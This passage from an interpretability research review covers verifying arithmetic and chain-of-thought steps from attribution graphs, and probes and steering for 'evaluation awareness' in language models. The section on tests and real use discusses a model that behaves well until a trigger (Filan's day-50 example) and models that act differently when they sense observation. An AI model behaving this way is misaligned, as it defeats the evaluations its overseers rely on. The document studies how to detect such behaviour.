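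The carry errors appeared to occur independently with a fixed probability p, so a sum with n columns where one could occur avoids them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 100-digit sum has about 19 of these columns, so if p were 1%, the model would avoid carry errors 83% of the time. A single, slightly unreliable procedure that the model keeps using beyond the usual lengths would be expected to produce a constant error rate per column. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which fits the alignment errors because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits. Bie and colleagues examined only answers, so this account of the internal mechanism remains a guess.

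*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) proposes judging each written step in a longer chain of reasoning by the computation that produced it. The method builds an attribution graph for each step, like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, converts the graph's structure into a fixed set of numerical features, and trains a classifier to predict from them whether the step is correct. The classifier learns from both correct and incorrect steps, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection would have only a trusted set to learn from.

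Results from simpler probes suggest that such a classifier may not work outside the domain it was trained on. Kazei trained probes to predict correct answers on one set of factual questions and tested them on others without retraining. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, but transfer collapsed in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. De Varda and colleagues' circuit measure, which needs no labelled answers, carried over from digits to words in three languages, but they tested it only on addition and subtraction.

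### Tests and real use

A model that behaves well until day 50, as in Filan's example, needs some internal signal that the situation has changed. The closest signal researchers have looked for in ordinary models is one that separates evaluations from real use. If the task is the same in both, the difference is a covariate shift in the surrounding text, which an ideal model would ignore.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could separate tests from ordinary use, even though nobody had explicitly trained the models to distinguish them. The best probe was trained on simple yes-or-no questions about being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.86 for Llama 3.2 1B. Probe results are only correlational, and test prompts often look different from users' messages, with numbered options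 or tidy formatting, so the probe may partly detect format. The same paper found that format explained most of the models' behavior when they were asked to tell the two contexts apart. Rewriting the prompts made the models' answers much worse, but a probe trained on the original format still reached at least 0.98.

The paper also steered an 8B model by changing the signal in several layers at once, which made the model label every real-use prompt in one benchmark as an evaluation. On 200 harmful requests, steering changed the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, while random directions had no effect. The model became safer when steered towards "real use" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation". A model that behaves well only under observation would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

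This is causal evidence that the signal can influence behaviour when amplified, but it doesn't establish that the signal has any influence at its natural strength. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model represents the difference, whether it mentions it, and whether the representation affects its output. A model may represent the difference but rarely mention it, so reading its replies is a poor way to check for the representation. In Olmo3-7B, steering had stronger effects at later stages of training, and these were helpful or harmful depending on the layer.

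A stricter experiment would give the model the same task twice, with the same wording and format except for one cue that it is a test, and then copy the activations at that cue from one run into the other. If this changed the answer, the cue would be causing the change at its natural strength. If the answer stayed the same, the model could still be representing the difference without using it for that task.
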